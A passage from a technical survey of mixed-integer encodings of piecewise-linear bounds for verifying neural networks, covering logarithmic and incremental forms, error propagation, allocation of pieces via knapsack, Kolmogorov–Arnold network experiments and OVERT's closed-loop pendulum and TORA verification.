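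The rule works only if the codes of neighbouring pieces differ in a single bit, as in a Gray code. Suppose the binaries are set to the code of piece j and an inner breakpoint has positive weight. Wherever the codes of the two pieces meeting at that breakpoint agree, they must also match the code of piece j. They differ in only one bit, and one of them must match piece j there too. That piece therefore has the same code as piece j, so it is piece j, and the breakpoint is one of its ends. Ordinary binary counting does not work because it numbers the second and third pieces 01 and 10, which differ in both bits, so no setting of the binaries would exclude the breakpoint between them.

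*Building Formulations for Piecewise Linear Relaxations of Nonlinear Functions* (2023) lists a variant called the disaggregated logarithmic form alongside the convex-combination, multiple-choice and incremental forms. This variant gives each piece its own two weights, so neighbouring pieces don't share a weight at their common breakpoint. It needs nearly twice as many continuous variables but can represent jumps. Huchette and Vielma observe that the logarithmic encodings are fast, but relatively few people use them because they are complex. Their software package PiecewiseLinearOpt generates the constraints automatically.

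### Sums of ReLUs, and OVERT's minima and maxima

Schwartz and colleagues rewrite their piecewise-linear approximation φ̂ as a sum of ReLUs. Let m₀, …, mₖ₋₁ be the slopes of its pieces from left to right. They prove that

φ̂(z) = φ̂(p₁) − m₀·ReLU(p₁ − z) + m₁·ReLU(z − p₁) + Σ (mⱼ − mⱼ₋₁)·ReLU(z − pⱼ),

where the sum runs from j = 2 to k − 1. To the left of p₁ only the first ReLU is active, and it gives the slope m₀. Moving right from p₁, each further ReLU switches on at its own breakpoint and changes the slope from mⱼ₋₁ to mⱼ. The neuron's output is a = φ̂(z) + r, where r is the bounded error.

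Each term t = ReLU(z − p) gets a binary w and the four inequalities of the exact ReLU encoding, shifted by the breakpoint:

t ≥ z − p, t ≥ 0, t ≤ (u − p)·w, t ≤ z − p − (l − p)·(1 − w)

The inequalities in the appendix of Schwartz and colleagues omit the shift, so an implementation needs to restore it. Their formulation uses k binary variables per activation. One is avoidable because ReLU(p₁ − z) = ReLU(z − p₁) − (z − p₁), which lets the first two terms share a ReLU.

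The main advantage of this form is that the rewritten network is a ReLU network with a bounded error at each activation, so a ReLU verifier that accepts such errors can analyse it. Schwartz and colleagues expect MILP solvers and the SMT-based tools Reluplex and Marabou to handle the errors directly, while bound-propagation tools such as CROWN would need changes to their code.

OVERT writes each bound as a weighted sum of hat functions. Sidrane and colleagues encode every minimum and maximum in that sum with binary variables, not SOS2 sets. An inner hat, max(0, min(·, ·)), contains one minimum and one maximum, and each end hat contains one maximum. A bound with k pieces has k − 1 inner hats and two end hats, so with one binary per minimum or maximum, it needs 2(k − 1) + 2 = 2k binaries. The two bounds together need 4k.

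### Size of each encoding

The counts below are for one activation and exclude z, a and limits on a single variable, such as λᵢ ≥ 0. The last column gives the totals for 100 neurons with eight pieces each, in the order binaries, continuous variables and constraints.

| Form | Binaries | Continuous variables | Constraints | 100 neurons, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS2 | 0 | k + 1 | 4, plus one SOS2 set | 0 / 900 / 400, plus 100 sets |
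| Convex combination | k | k + 1 | k + 6 | 800 / 900 / 1,400 |
| Multiple choice | k | k | 2k + 4 | 800 / 800 / 2,000 |
| Incremental | k − 1 | k | 2k + 1 | 700 / 800 / 1,700 |
| Logarithmic | ⌈log₂ k⌉ | k + 1 | 2⌈log₂ k⌉ + 4 | 300 / 900 / 1,000 |
| Disaggregated logarithmic | ⌈log₂ k⌉ | 2k | 2⌈log₂ k⌉ + 4 | 300 / 1,600 / 1,000 |
| Sum of ReLUs, with error | k | k + 1 | 3k + 1 | 800 / 900 / 2,500 |
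| OVERT's minima and maxima | 4k | 4k | 14k | 3,200 / 3,200 / 11,200 |

Doubling the number of pieces adds only one binary per neuron in the logarithmic form, but it doubles the number of binaries in the convex-combination form. The number of binaries only partly predicts how hard the MILP is to solve. Sidrane and colleagues found that adding pieces to their bounds did not immediately make the MILP harder to solve, and that solving was much more sensitive to the binaries from the ReLU network.

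### How tight the relaxations are

Before it branches, the solver lets every binary take fractional values and ignores the SOS2 conditions. Anderson and colleagues distinguish two levels of tightness for the resulting linear relaxation. An encoding is sharp if the pairs (z, a) that the relaxation allows form the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing them) of the pairs that the full encoding allows. It is ideal if it is sharp and the binaries are whole numbers at every corner of the relaxation. The corners matter because solvers usually find their optimum at one.

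The multiple-choice, incremental and logarithmic forms are ideal, and *Merits of the Incremental Method* classes the SOS2 model with them. The convex-combination form with binaries is sharp but not ideal. With four pieces, for example, its relaxation has a corner at λ₂ = λ₃ = ½ and y₁ = y₃ = ½, with all other variables zero. The weights already lie on the third piece, as the SOS2 condition requires, but the binaries are fractional, so the solver may branch unnecessarily.

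Even an ideal encoding gives a weak bound before the solver branches. The convex hull of the piecewise-linear bounds contains the convex hull of the curve, however many pieces there are. In the two-neuron network, the convex hulls of tanh on [−4, 4] and [−2, 2] allow an output of about 0.684, near x = 0.61. The true maximum is 0.300, but because 0.684 exceeds the threshold of 0.35, no choice of breakpoints can prove the threshold without branching. Extra pieces help mainly deeper in the search.

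The sum of ReLUs is looser still, because the solver relaxes each ReLU separately. The looseness depends on the constants u − p and l − p in the inequalities. These are big-M constants, which switch an inequality off when the binary takes the other value. They must be large enough for every z in the pre-activation interval, so a wider interval requires larger constants, which allow a wider range of outputs when the binary is fractional. For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the relaxation at z = 0 allows any output up to −lu/(u − l), which is 1 on [−2, 2] and 2 on [−4, 4].

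A crude three-piece approximation to tanh shows how this adds up. Let φ̂ equal −1 up to z = −1, then z, then 1 from z = 1 onwards. As a sum of ReLUs, φ̂(z) = −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1). Its true value at z = 0 is 0, but on the interval [−R, R] the relaxed sum allows (R − 1)/2 there, whereas a sharp encoding allows only (R − 1)/(R + 1):

| Pre-activation interval | Highest output at z = 0, sharp encoding | Highest output at z = 0, sum of ReLUs |
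|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| [−4, 4] | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| [−8, 8] | 0.78 | 3.5 |

On the widest interval, the relaxed sum allows an output 3.5 times the largest value of φ̂. Adding the constraint −1 ≤ φ̂(z) ≤ 1 removes the worst of this excess but leaves the sum looser than the sharp encoding. OVERT's sums of hats have the same weakness. To limit it, Sidrane and colleagues take the constants from bounds already computed for each variable, and they describe the resulting encoding as tighter than the usual big-M one.

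All of these encodings depend only on the value of z, not on the inputs that produced it, which is also why the relaxed two-input ReLU in the first section was too loose. Anderson and colleagues show that the excess grows with the number of inputs and the width of their ranges. If a ReLU sums an even number η of inputs from [−γ, γ], and the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, its true output is 0, but the big-M encoding allows an output of γη/2. For a hundred inputs between −1 and 1, that is 50. With tanh in place of the ReLU, even a sharp encoding in z allows about 0.94 where the true output is 0.

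For ReLUs, a multiple-choice form that copies every input closes this gap, but a layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs then needs 10,200 continuous variables instead of 200. Anderson and colleagues also report that practitioners commonly find multiple-choice forms slower to solve than their tightness would suggest. Their own encoding keeps a single binary per ReLU. It has exponentially many inequalities, but the solver adds only those that its current solution violates. On image-classification networks, a few rounds of adding these inequalities improved solution times by orders of magnitude. The same inequalities apply to each term in a sum of ReLUs, but they tighten each term separately, not the sum as a whole.

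### Branching between fixed breakpoints

To branch on an SOS2 set, the solver picks an inner breakpoint pₛ and creates two subproblems. One sets every weight to the right of pₛ to zero, so z ≤ pₛ, and the other sets every weight to the left of pₛ to zero, so z ≥ pₛ. Each subproblem has a narrower pre-activation interval, and its relaxation is the convex hull of fewer pieces.

Branching narrows the range of outputs in the example at z = 1, where tanh is 0.762. Before any branching, the relaxation allows outputs from 0.361 to 0.844. Branching at 0 and keeping the right-hand side raises the lower end to 0.441, because the solver can no longer put weight on the breakpoints −2 and −1. Branching again at 1 raises it to 0.761. Each branch now contains only one piece, so the range is exactly the gap between the two piecewise-linear bounds.

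The incremental form produces the same subproblems. Setting yⱼ = 0 stops filling at pⱼ, so z ≤ pⱼ, and setting yⱼ = 1 fills every piece up to pⱼ, so z ≥ pⱼ. Each binary in a sum of ReLUs also divides the interval at a breakpoint, but fixing one does not by itself tighten the other ReLUs. The solver has to use the new limit on z to determine which of them are now certainly on or off.

Branching is less balanced in the convex-combination and multiple-choice forms. Setting yⱼ = 1 selects a single piece, but setting yⱼ = 0 excludes only that piece. If it is an inner piece, its two end points still belong to its neighbours, so the convex hull stays the same and the bound does not improve. In the example, excluding [0, 1] still allows z in [−2, 0] or [1, 2], and the relaxation also allows the values in between.

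The logarithmic form has a similar problem with some of its binaries. In the four-piece example, fixing y₂ separates [−2, 0] from [0, 2]. Setting y₁ = 1 leaves the middle pieces, [−1, 1], but setting y₁ = 0 leaves the outer pieces, [−2, −1] and [1, 2]. Setting y₁ = 0 therefore removes only the breakpoint at 0, which is not a corner of the convex hull, so the relaxation does not tighten. Huchette and Vielma found that the corresponding branch left the relaxation largely unchanged for a different four-piece function.

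Huchette and Vielma replace the binaries with general integers. The codes must be distinct, each must be a corner of the convex hull of all the codes, and that hull must contain no other integer points. For four pieces, the codes (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) meet these conditions. The pieces that remain after branching are then always next to each other. For example, y₁ ≤ 0 leaves the first piece and y₁ ≥ 1 leaves the other three. The relaxation may still put some weight on an excluded breakpoint. Huchette and Vielma report that their integer encodings solve harder problems 1.5 to 3 times as fast as existing ones. *A geometric way to build strong mixed-integer programming formulations* (2018) describes this "zig-zag" encoding and the logarithmic one as the best available for continuous piecewise-linear functions of one variable.

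Whichever form the solver uses, branching can only restrict z to a union of the pieces chosen in advance. In the example, the search on the second neuron ends at [0, 1], where the best lower bound with a single piece is the secant, about 0.762z. Even if the encoding of the first neuron were exact, the MILP would allow an output of 0.382 near x = 0.53, where the network's output is 0.300. However long it ran, the solver would report a maximum of at least 0.382, and the property would remain unproved.

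Branching on the value of z instead of on the encoding's variables does not help either. *Spatial branch-and-bound for nonconvex separable piecewise linear optimization* takes this approach, which needs no SOS2 sets or binaries. A cut at z = 0.5 would leave the same secant on both sides, because the function being optimised is the piecewise-linear bound, not tanh. Adding a breakpoint at 0.5, with new secants on [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], would lower the 0.382 to 0.312, which is enough to prove the property.

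## From the error at one neuron to the error at the output

Choosing 0.5 as the extra breakpoint was easy only because the maximum of the two-neuron network is known. Normally a verifier has to fix the number of pieces at every neuron before it has found where the output is largest. Choosing these numbers well requires a bound on how far the error at one neuron can move the output.

### How local errors travel

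Let f̂ be the network that results from replacing each activation φ in f with a piecewise-linear function φ̂, and let e be the local error at a neuron. For the same input x, that neuron receives a pre-activation z in f and a slightly different one, ẑ, in f̂, because the neurons before it have errors of their own. The difference between its two outputs therefore has two parts:

|φ(z) − φ̂(ẑ)| ≤ |φ(z) − φ(ẑ)| + |φ(ẑ) − φ̂(ẑ)| ≤ Λ|z − ẑ| + e

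Here Λ is the steepest slope of φ on the pre-activation interval. Since z is a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, |z − ẑ| is at most Σ |wⱼ|Δⱼ, where Δⱼ is the difference at neuron j of that layer. The difference Δ at the current neuron then satisfies

Δ ≤ e + Λ Σ |wⱼ|Δⱼ

In the first hidden layer, both networks receive the same input, so Δ is at most e. Applying the inequality layer by layer gives the main theorem of Schwartz and colleagues:

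|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ E, where E = Σ Sₙeₙ

The sum runs over all neurons n, and Sₙ is a fixed number for each neuron, its sensitivity. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, S is the absolute value of its weight in the output. For a neuron j in an earlier layer,

Sⱼ = Σ SₖΛₖ|wₖⱼ|,

where k runs over the neurons of the next layer and wₖⱼ is the weight from j to k. One pass from the output back to the input computes every sensitivity.

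Similar results exist outside verification. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) multiplies absolute weight matrices in the same way to bound the effect of a faulty input, for activations whose slope never exceeds 1. *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions* (2020) proves an error-propagation theorem for networks whose curved activations are replaced by linear pieces, and cites earlier observations that such errors grow exponentially from layer to layer.

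The error bound can grow quickly from layer to layer. The steepest slope is 1 for tanh and ¼ for the sigmoid, both at zero. Suppose the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 10, and every neuron in one layer is off by e. Three layers later, the bound is 1,000e for tanh but only about 16e for the sigmoid, before counting any errors the later layers add. The number of pieces grows as one over the square root of the local error, so offsetting a factor of 1,000 takes about 32 times as many pieces in the early layer.

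The theorem compares two networks, whereas a MILP allows a range of outputs at every neuron, but the same argument works. If the MILP uses separate upper and lower bounds, each within e of the curve, every output it allows at a neuron is within e of φ(z), so its maximum is at most E above the true maximum. With the error band of Schwartz and colleagues, a = φ̂(z) + r, the output can be e away from φ̂(z), which can itself be e away from the curve, so the guarantee weakens to 2E.

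### The two-neuron network with 24 pieces

The two-neuron network outputs tanh(2x) − tanh(x) for x in [−2, 2]. Its true maximum is 0.3003 and the threshold is 0.35, which leaves a margin of 0.0497. Both neurons feed the output directly, with weights 1 and −1, so both sensitivities are 1, and the two local errors can add up to 0.0497 without pushing the output bound above the threshold.

Equal pieces of width 0.5 give each neuron a local error of at most 0.770 × 0.5²/8, or about 0.0241. The first neuron's interval, [−4, 4], needs 16 of them and the second neuron's, [−2, 2], needs 8. Both partitions have a breakpoint at 0, so secants and midpoint tangents can supply the upper and lower bounds, encoded in the multiple-choice form because the tangents jump at breakpoints. The output error is at most 0.0481, and the MILP's maximum is at most

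0.3003 + 0.0481 = 0.3484,

which is below 0.35. The 24 pieces are enough to prove the property.

The solver would report a maximum of about 0.322 at x = 0.5, where the upper bound on the first neuron is 0.784 and the lower bound on the second is 0.462. The error band also works with these 24 pieces, although its advance guarantee is only 0.397. The secant approximation alone has a maximum of 0.2995, and the two error terms can add at most 0.0481, bringing it to about 0.348.

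This count is sufficient but not minimal. Tanh is so flat beyond 2 that one piece on [2, 4] can replace four without raising the local error above 0.0241, and likewise on [−4, −2]. That leaves 10 + 8 pieces. The second neuron can also use one piece on [1, 2] and one on [−2, −1], for a total of 10 + 6. Its local error then rises to 0.053, which exceeds the whole margin, so the theorem no longer guarantees a proof. The MILP still proves the property because the larger errors occur only where the real output is at most 0.202.

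The number of pieces needed grows quickly as the threshold tightens. Lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.31 shrinks the margin to 0.0097, and the same calculation with equal pieces then gives 36 + 18 pieces.

### Why the bound is pessimistic

Even in this network, which has no later layers to amplify the errors, the guarantee of 0.348 is above the 0.322 that the solver would find. The theorem adds the two neurons' largest errors, which need not occur at the same input. At x = 0.5, the second neuron's pre-activation is at a breakpoint, where its lower bound touches the curve, so only the first neuron contributes an error.

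Schwartz and colleagues point out two further losses in deeper networks. They attribute most of the slack they see to the slope bound Λ, which is the steepest slope on the whole interval rather than the slope at the inputs that actually occur. A tanh neuron with the interval [−4, 4] has Λ = 1, but its slope at z = 3 is about 0.01. The neuron shrinks an error arriving there about a hundredfold, while the theorem's bound counts it at full size.

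The other loss comes from taking the absolute values of the weights, which ignores cancellation. Suppose a neuron with error e feeds two tanh neurons with weights 2 and −3, and the output is the sum of those two. The sensitivity is 2 + 3 = 5. But a positive error raises one tanh neuron by at most 2e and lowers the other by at most 3e, so the output changes by at most 3e. If both tanh neurons have inputs near zero, where the slopes are almost equal, the output changes by only about e.

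A verifier can preserve some of this cancellation by computing an interval for the signed difference between two networks, [−3e, 2e] in the example, instead of a limit on its size. *DiffRNN* (2020) does this for pairs of recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. For a small sigmoid network, it bounded the output difference by [−0.34, 0.54], more than three times tighter than an existing tool's result for the two networks combined. *QEBVerif* (2022) uses difference intervals to compare a network with a copy that stores its numbers at lower precision. If the intervals are inconclusive, it adds them as constraints to a MILP, which usually takes longer. Verifying with a piecewise-linear approximation poses a problem of the same form, though neither method was designed for it, because f and f̂ differ slightly at every neuron and the verifier must bound the difference at the output.

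Judging a bound one neuron at a time also has a more basic problem, which is that lines that fit the curve more closely can produce a worse output bound. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two sigmoid neurons whose pre-activations are in [−2, 2]. The property holds if the output stays positive. Lines that minimise the area between line and curve give the output range [−0.079, 6.073], which does not prove the property. Tangents at the two ends of the interval lie much farther from the curve on average, but they give [0.177, 5.817], which does. At z = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881. The end tangent matches it exactly, while the area-minimising upper line is at 0.935. A linear bound on the output is extreme at a corner of the input region, so accuracy at the ends of an interval can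 matter more than the average fit.

Zhang and colleagues show that finding the tightest lines for the whole network is a non-convex optimisation problem that is hard to solve in practice. When all the weights are non-negative, nothing cancels, and they can guarantee the tightest result by choosing the lines neuron by neuron. Their examples use one line on each side of the curve. With many pieces, every bound is close to the curve everywhere, which leaves less room for such reversals.

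### Dividing a fixed number of pieces among neurons

Although the theorem overstates the output error, it can still help identify which neurons should get more pieces. Schwartz and colleagues fix the total number of pieces, B, because it determines the size of the MILP, and look for the division among neurons that minimises Σ Sₙeₙ(pₙ). Here eₙ(p) is the smallest local error possible at neuron n with p pieces, taken from the tables that Bellman's algorithm produces.

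This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem. Items come in groups, and one must choose exactly one from each group to maximize the total value while keeping the total weight within a limit. Here, each neuron is a group and each possible number of pieces is an item. An item with p pieces has weight p and value −Sₙeₙ(p), so maximizing the total value minimizes the weighted error.

Dynamic programming solves the problem exactly. Let V(n, b) be the smallest weighted error that neuron n and all the neurons after it can achieve with b pieces. Then

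V(n, b) = min over p of Sₙeₙ(p) + V(n + 1, b − p)

With N neurons and at most k pieces per neuron, the running time is of order N·B·k. Schwartz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete by reducing the ordinary knapsack problem to it. It is still tractable here because the weights are small whole numbers and the budget never needs to exceed N·k. *Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items* (2026) gives another exact algorithm for such cases, whose running time depends on the largest item weight rather than the total budget.

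The February 2026 version of the work by Schwartz and colleagues posed the reverse problem, fixing a permitted output error and minimising the number of pieces. There, the weights are errors, which a dynamic program must first round to a grid. The choice of pieces also depends on the absolute size of E, so a pessimistic bound adds unnecessary pieces. With a fixed budget of pieces, only the relative sizes of the sensitivities matter, so the division of pieces stays the same if the theorem overstates all the sensitivities by the same factor.

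For smooth activations and many pieces, the local error with p pieces is about C/p², where C depends on the curve and the interval. If Sₙ is the sensitivity of neuron n, minimising Σ SₙCₙ/pₙ² for a fixed total number of pieces makes each pₙ proportional to the cube root of SₙCₙ. A neuron with eight times the sensitivity of another and the same C should therefore get about twice as many pieces. For example, suppose two neurons with the same C and sensitivities of 8 and 1 share 12 pieces. Giving each neuron six pieces produces an error of 9C/36 = 0.25C. Giving eight to the more sensitive neuron and four to the other reduces the error by a quarter, to 8C/64 + C/16 ≈ 0.19C.

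The neurons in the two-neuron network have equal sensitivities but different intervals. With equal-width pieces, dividing the 24 pieces as 14 + 10 instead of 16 + 8 lowers the guaranteed output error from 0.0481 to 0.0468. The gain is small because 16 + 8 was already close to the best division.

### Experiments on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Schwartz and colleagues tested the allocation on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). Unlike a sigmoid or tanh network, a KAN learns a separate function of one variable for each connection, and its nodes add the results. The learned functions in the experiments are weighted sums of bell-shaped curves. Schwartz and colleagues chose KANs because each function has its own shape, so no single approximation can serve the whole network.

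The 14 networks range from 20 to about 53,200 parameters. Most approximate mathematical functions, and the others include a weather forecaster, a network that predicts knee angles from prosthesis sensors, and a model of power flow in an electricity grid. The inputs lie within r of zero, for seven values of r from 0.01 to 5.

Schwartz and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the same total number of pieces among the learned functions, with an average of between 2 and 7 pieces per function. Uniform allocation gives every function the same number, and optimised allocation chooses the numbers by solving the knapsack problem, here as an integer program. Both place the breakpoints with Bellman's algorithm and then solve the same kind of MILP. They measured the width of the output range that each method can guarantee, so smaller is better. For networks with several outputs, they used the largest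 width among the first five.

Interval arithmetic provides a further baseline. For a KAN, it takes the smallest and largest value of each learned function over its input interval and adds the results, a method that *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) also uses to certify KANs. With an average of five pieces per function, the widths for five of the networks were:

| Network (parameters) | r | Interval arithmetic | Uniform | Optimised |
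|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (22,272) | 0.01 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |
| | 0.1 | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.691 |
| Prosthesis (3,616) | 0.01 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| | 0.1 | 1.009 | 0.989 | 1.018 |
| Spherical harmonic (140) | 0.01 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| | 0.1 | 3.947 | 3.946 | 2.691 |
| Product of two inputs (60) | 0.01 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| | 0.1 | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.031 |
| Bessel function (20) | 0.01 | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
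| | 0.1 | 1.327 | 1.327 | 1.327 |

Schwartz and colleagues report these widths for 13 networks. On ten of them, optimised allocation gave a narrower range than uniform allocation at both radii. At r = 0.01, the range was 29% narrower for the weather network and 31% narrower for the spherical harmonic network. The Bessel network has only one learned function, so there was nothing to allocate. For the prosthesis and product networks, optimised allocation gave wider ranges, by about 6% and 3% at r = 0.01. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the relative sensitivities are usually good enough to guide the allocation, which fits the ten improvements. The two exceptions show that a lower value of Σ Sₙeₙ does not guarantee a narrower output range.

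In those two cases, the optimised MILP was also worse than plain interval arithmetic. Adding the interval limits on each neuron's output to the MILP would prevent this by ensuring that its result is never wider. Uniform allocation, with five pieces per function, matched interval arithmetic to three decimals on seven of the 13 networks at r = 0.01, even though interval arithmetic is far simpler.

The widths also seem large for such small input regions. The Bessel network approximates J₀(20x), which varies by only about 0.01 when x is within 0.01 of zero, yet all three methods report a range more than 1 wide. If the network has learned its target even roughly, almost all of that width comes from loose bounds. The experiments show that one allocation is usually better than another, but they don't show that either comes close to the true range.

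At r = 5, a larger budget of pieces generally narrowed the ranges from optimised allocation, but it did not narrow many of those from uniform allocation. Giving a function another piece cannot raise its best local error, but it moves the breakpoints, so the new approximation can be looser at the inputs that determine the output bound.

The two methods' MILPs had the same number of pieces and took broadly similar times to solve. Preparing the optimised version took longer than solving the MILP on the smallest networks, but the preparation time was negligible on the three largest networks compared. A verifier can reuse the approximation for further questions about the same network, as long as the inputs stay in the range it was built for. Schwartz and colleagues ran each experiment once, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per MILP.

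The largest network, the grid model with 53,200 parameters, exceeded that limit under both methods for all but the smallest budgets, and Schwartz and colleagues left it out of the analysis. Its layout implies 6,656 learned functions. With one binary variable per piece, two pieces per function require 13,312 binary variables, nearly as many as the weather network needs with five pieces per function. Better allocation makes each piece more useful, but every function still needs at least one.

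The size of the benefit remains untested for sigmoid and tanh networks. In each network, all neurons share the same curve, so only the sensitivities and pre-activation intervals vary. Where these are similar across a layer, uniform allocation should be close to the best. Between layers, the sensitivities can differ by orders of magnitude, as in the earlier calculation, and the early layers should then receive many more pieces.

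### When the solver reports a violation

Suppose the true maximum of the network is m, and the maximum of a MILP with separate upper and lower bounds is U. Since the MILP contains every behaviour of the network, and its output error is at most E,

m ≤ U ≤ m + E

If U is below the threshold c, then so is m, and the proof is valid however coarse the pieces are. If U is at least c + E, then m is at least c and the property is false, even if the point the solver returns is not a real violation. If U is at least c but below c + E, the MILP alone cannot decide. In a deep network, E is usually so large that U reaches c + E for few false properties, so the verifier normally has to run the point the solver returns through the real network to check whether it is a violation.

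The 24-piece model of the two-neuron network is an example of the undecided case when the threshold is 0.31. The MILP's maximum is 0.322, at x = 0.5, which is above the threshold and looks like a violation. The real network's output there is 0.2995, so the counterexample is spurious. The property is true, since the real maximum is 0.3003.

A longer run can turn a timeout into a proof only if U is below the threshold. With these 24 pieces, U is 0.322, which is above the threshold of 0.31, so the verifier needs a finer partition or new bounds on narrower intervals.

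## Fixed bounds in the verification of closed-loop systems

A neural network that controls a machine forms a closed loop with it. The network reads the machine's state and chooses an action, the action changes the state, and the network reads the new state. Sidrane and colleagues built OVERT to verify such loops. In their pendulum problem, the state consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω, and a ReLU network c chooses the torque at the pivot. With their parameter values, one time step is

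θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.1ωₜ

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + 0.2 sin(θₜ) + 0.8c(θₜ, ωₜ)

The pendulum starts with θ between 1 and 1.2 radians and ω between 0 and 0.2. The property to prove is that θ stays above −0.2167 for 25 steps.

Verifying the network alone cannot establish this property, because it concerns the motion that the network and the pendulum produce together. Computing the state after 25 steps from the initial state means applying the sine and the network 25 times each, with each step's output feeding the next. The functions are the same at every step, but their input ranges differ, and any looseness in the bounds at one step widens the input ranges at the next.

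### From equations of motion to one MILP

OVERT first rewrites the equations of motion so that every curved function has a single input. It introduces a new variable for each intermediate result. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes

v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂, v₄ = sin(v₃)

Only three of these equations are nonlinear, and each of those has one input. A product xy has two inputs, so OVERT rewrites it as exp(log x + log y), after shifting and rescaling both variables to keep the logarithms' inputs positive. Each product therefore requires three nonlinear functions. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) uses only two, by rewriting xy as ¼((x + y)² − (x − y)²).

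OVERT then replaces each nonlinear equation with its area-minimising bounds and leaves the linear equations as they are. Together with the exact encoding of the ReLU controller, this gives a MILP for one time step.

To cover k steps, OVERT makes k copies of this model and uses the state variables at the end of each copy as the inputs of the next. It can then handle two kinds of query. To compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in after k steps, it minimises and maximises each state variable separately. This produces a box and requires solving 2n optimisation problems for a system with n state variables. To stay sound, OVERT takes each side of the box from the bound that the solver has proved, not from the best point the solver has found.

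The alternative is a feasibility query, which has no objective. OVERT adds the negation of the property as a constraint and checks whether any solution exists. If none does, the property holds at that step. If the solver finds one, OVERT can simulate the real system from the same starting state to see whether the solution is spurious.

### One-step boxes and multi-step queries

The quickest way to follow the system over time is to compute a box after one step, start the next step from that box, and repeat. Each model then covers a single step, but the boxes grow too large because they discard the relationships between the state variables. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

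A rotation shows how much error can build up from enclosing the set of states in a box at every step. Suppose a system rotates its two state variables by 45° around the origin at each step, starting from the square in which both lie between −1 and 1. After one step, the smallest upright box containing the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. Rotating that box and enclosing it in another gives a box twice as wide as the original, although the true set after two steps is the original square. After eight steps, the box is 16 times too wide. The system is linear, so none of this error comes from approximating a curve. A single query covering all eight steps would return the original square exactly.

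OVERT combines the two. For the pendulum, it computes one-step boxes for steps 1 to 9 and then solves a ten-step query from the initial set. The much tighter box from that query is the starting point for steps 11 to 20, and a final five-step query reaches step 25.

The one-step boxes also determine where the breakpoints go. To bound the sine at step 7, OVERT needs a range for θ at that step, which it gets from the box from the previous step. Each time step therefore has its own partition, built on its own range. These partitions are fixed within a query because the breakpoints for all ten steps are in place before the solver starts.

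Siefert and colleagues, by contrast, build one model of a step over a fixed domain and reuse it at every step, which saves the work of rebuilding the bounds. They illustrate their method with the sine on [−4, 4], using 20 equal pieces of width 0.4. By the secant formula, the error on the piece from 0.8 to 1.2 is at most 0.932 × 0.4²/8, or about 0.019. At the first step of OVERT's pendulum problem, θ lies in [1, 1.2]. A single secant fitted to that interval has an error of at most 0.932 × 0.2²/8, or about 0.005, which is a quarter of the bound for the fixed piece.

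Rebuilding the bounds works less well when the one-step boxes are loose. If a box is twice as wide as it needs to be, the same number of pieces leaves about four times the local error. When a multi-step query returns a tighter box, OVERT does not rebuild the bounds for earlier steps, so only the later steps benefit.

### Results with ReLU controllers

Sidrane and colleagues tested four systems: the pendulum, a spring-mounted cart that a rotating mass inside it can move (TORA), a car that must reach a goal region, and a car that must keep its distance from the one ahead. They used enough pieces to keep the largest relative error of every bound below 2%.

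For the pendulum with two layers of 25 neurons (S1), the one-step boxes alone were too loose to prove the property. With multi-step queries at steps 10, 20 and 25, OVERT proved it in 99 seconds. With two layers of 50 neurons, tightening the boxes with multi-step queries increased the time from less than 4 minutes to just under 12.

NNV, a tool that propagates sets through the network and the dynamics, took 483 seconds on S1 and failed to prove the property. Over the first 20 steps, the dimensions of its sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude larger than OVERT's. On the smallest TORA problem, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes by step 8 and did not finish in 12 hours. Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for discrete time steps to NNV, so the comparison does not test NNV in the setting it was designed for.

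Posing the question as a feasibility query made a large difference on TORA:

| Problem | Controller's hidden layers | Steps | Computing reachable sets | Feasibility queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum S1 | 25, 25 | 25 | 99 s | 77 s |
| TORA T1 | 25, 25, 25 | 15 | 232 s | 79 s |
| TORA T3 | 100, 100, 100 | 15 | over 18 hours | under 9 minutes |

On T3, the feasibility queries were more than 120 times as fast as the reachable-set queries, even though they covered up to 15 steps at once and the reachable-set queries covered only five. Sidrane and colleagues suspect an interaction between the wide layers and the optimisation problems. Part of the reason may be that a feasibility query can stop as soon as the solver's bounds exclude the unsafe states, whereas an optimisation must continue until the best value found and the proved bound are nearly equal. Each box takes eight such optimisations,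 two for each of TORA's four state variables.

Reachable sets can still be worth the time because the same sets can be used to check several properties. For the largest car controller, the boxes never fitted inside the goal region, so they could not prove that the car arrives. But they never overlapped the region either, which proves that the car does not arrive within the ten steps. A feasibility approach would have needed a new set of queries to check this.

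The finding that extra pieces slow the solver much less than the controller's binaries may be partly due to the small number of sines. Each step of S1 contains one sine and 50 ReLUs, so a ten-step query contains ten sines and up to 500 binaries for ReLUs. The controller's weights also affect solving time. When Sidrane and colleagues retrained a controller of T1's size with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, computing the reachable sets became significantly faster.

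### OvertPoly

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane et al., 2025) presents OvertPoly, which still bounds one-variable functions with OVERT but combines the bounds differently. OVERT keeps every intermediate variable in the MILP, and the solver handles their interactions. OvertPoly combines the bounds before the solver starts, so each state variable's update function has one upper and one lower bound.

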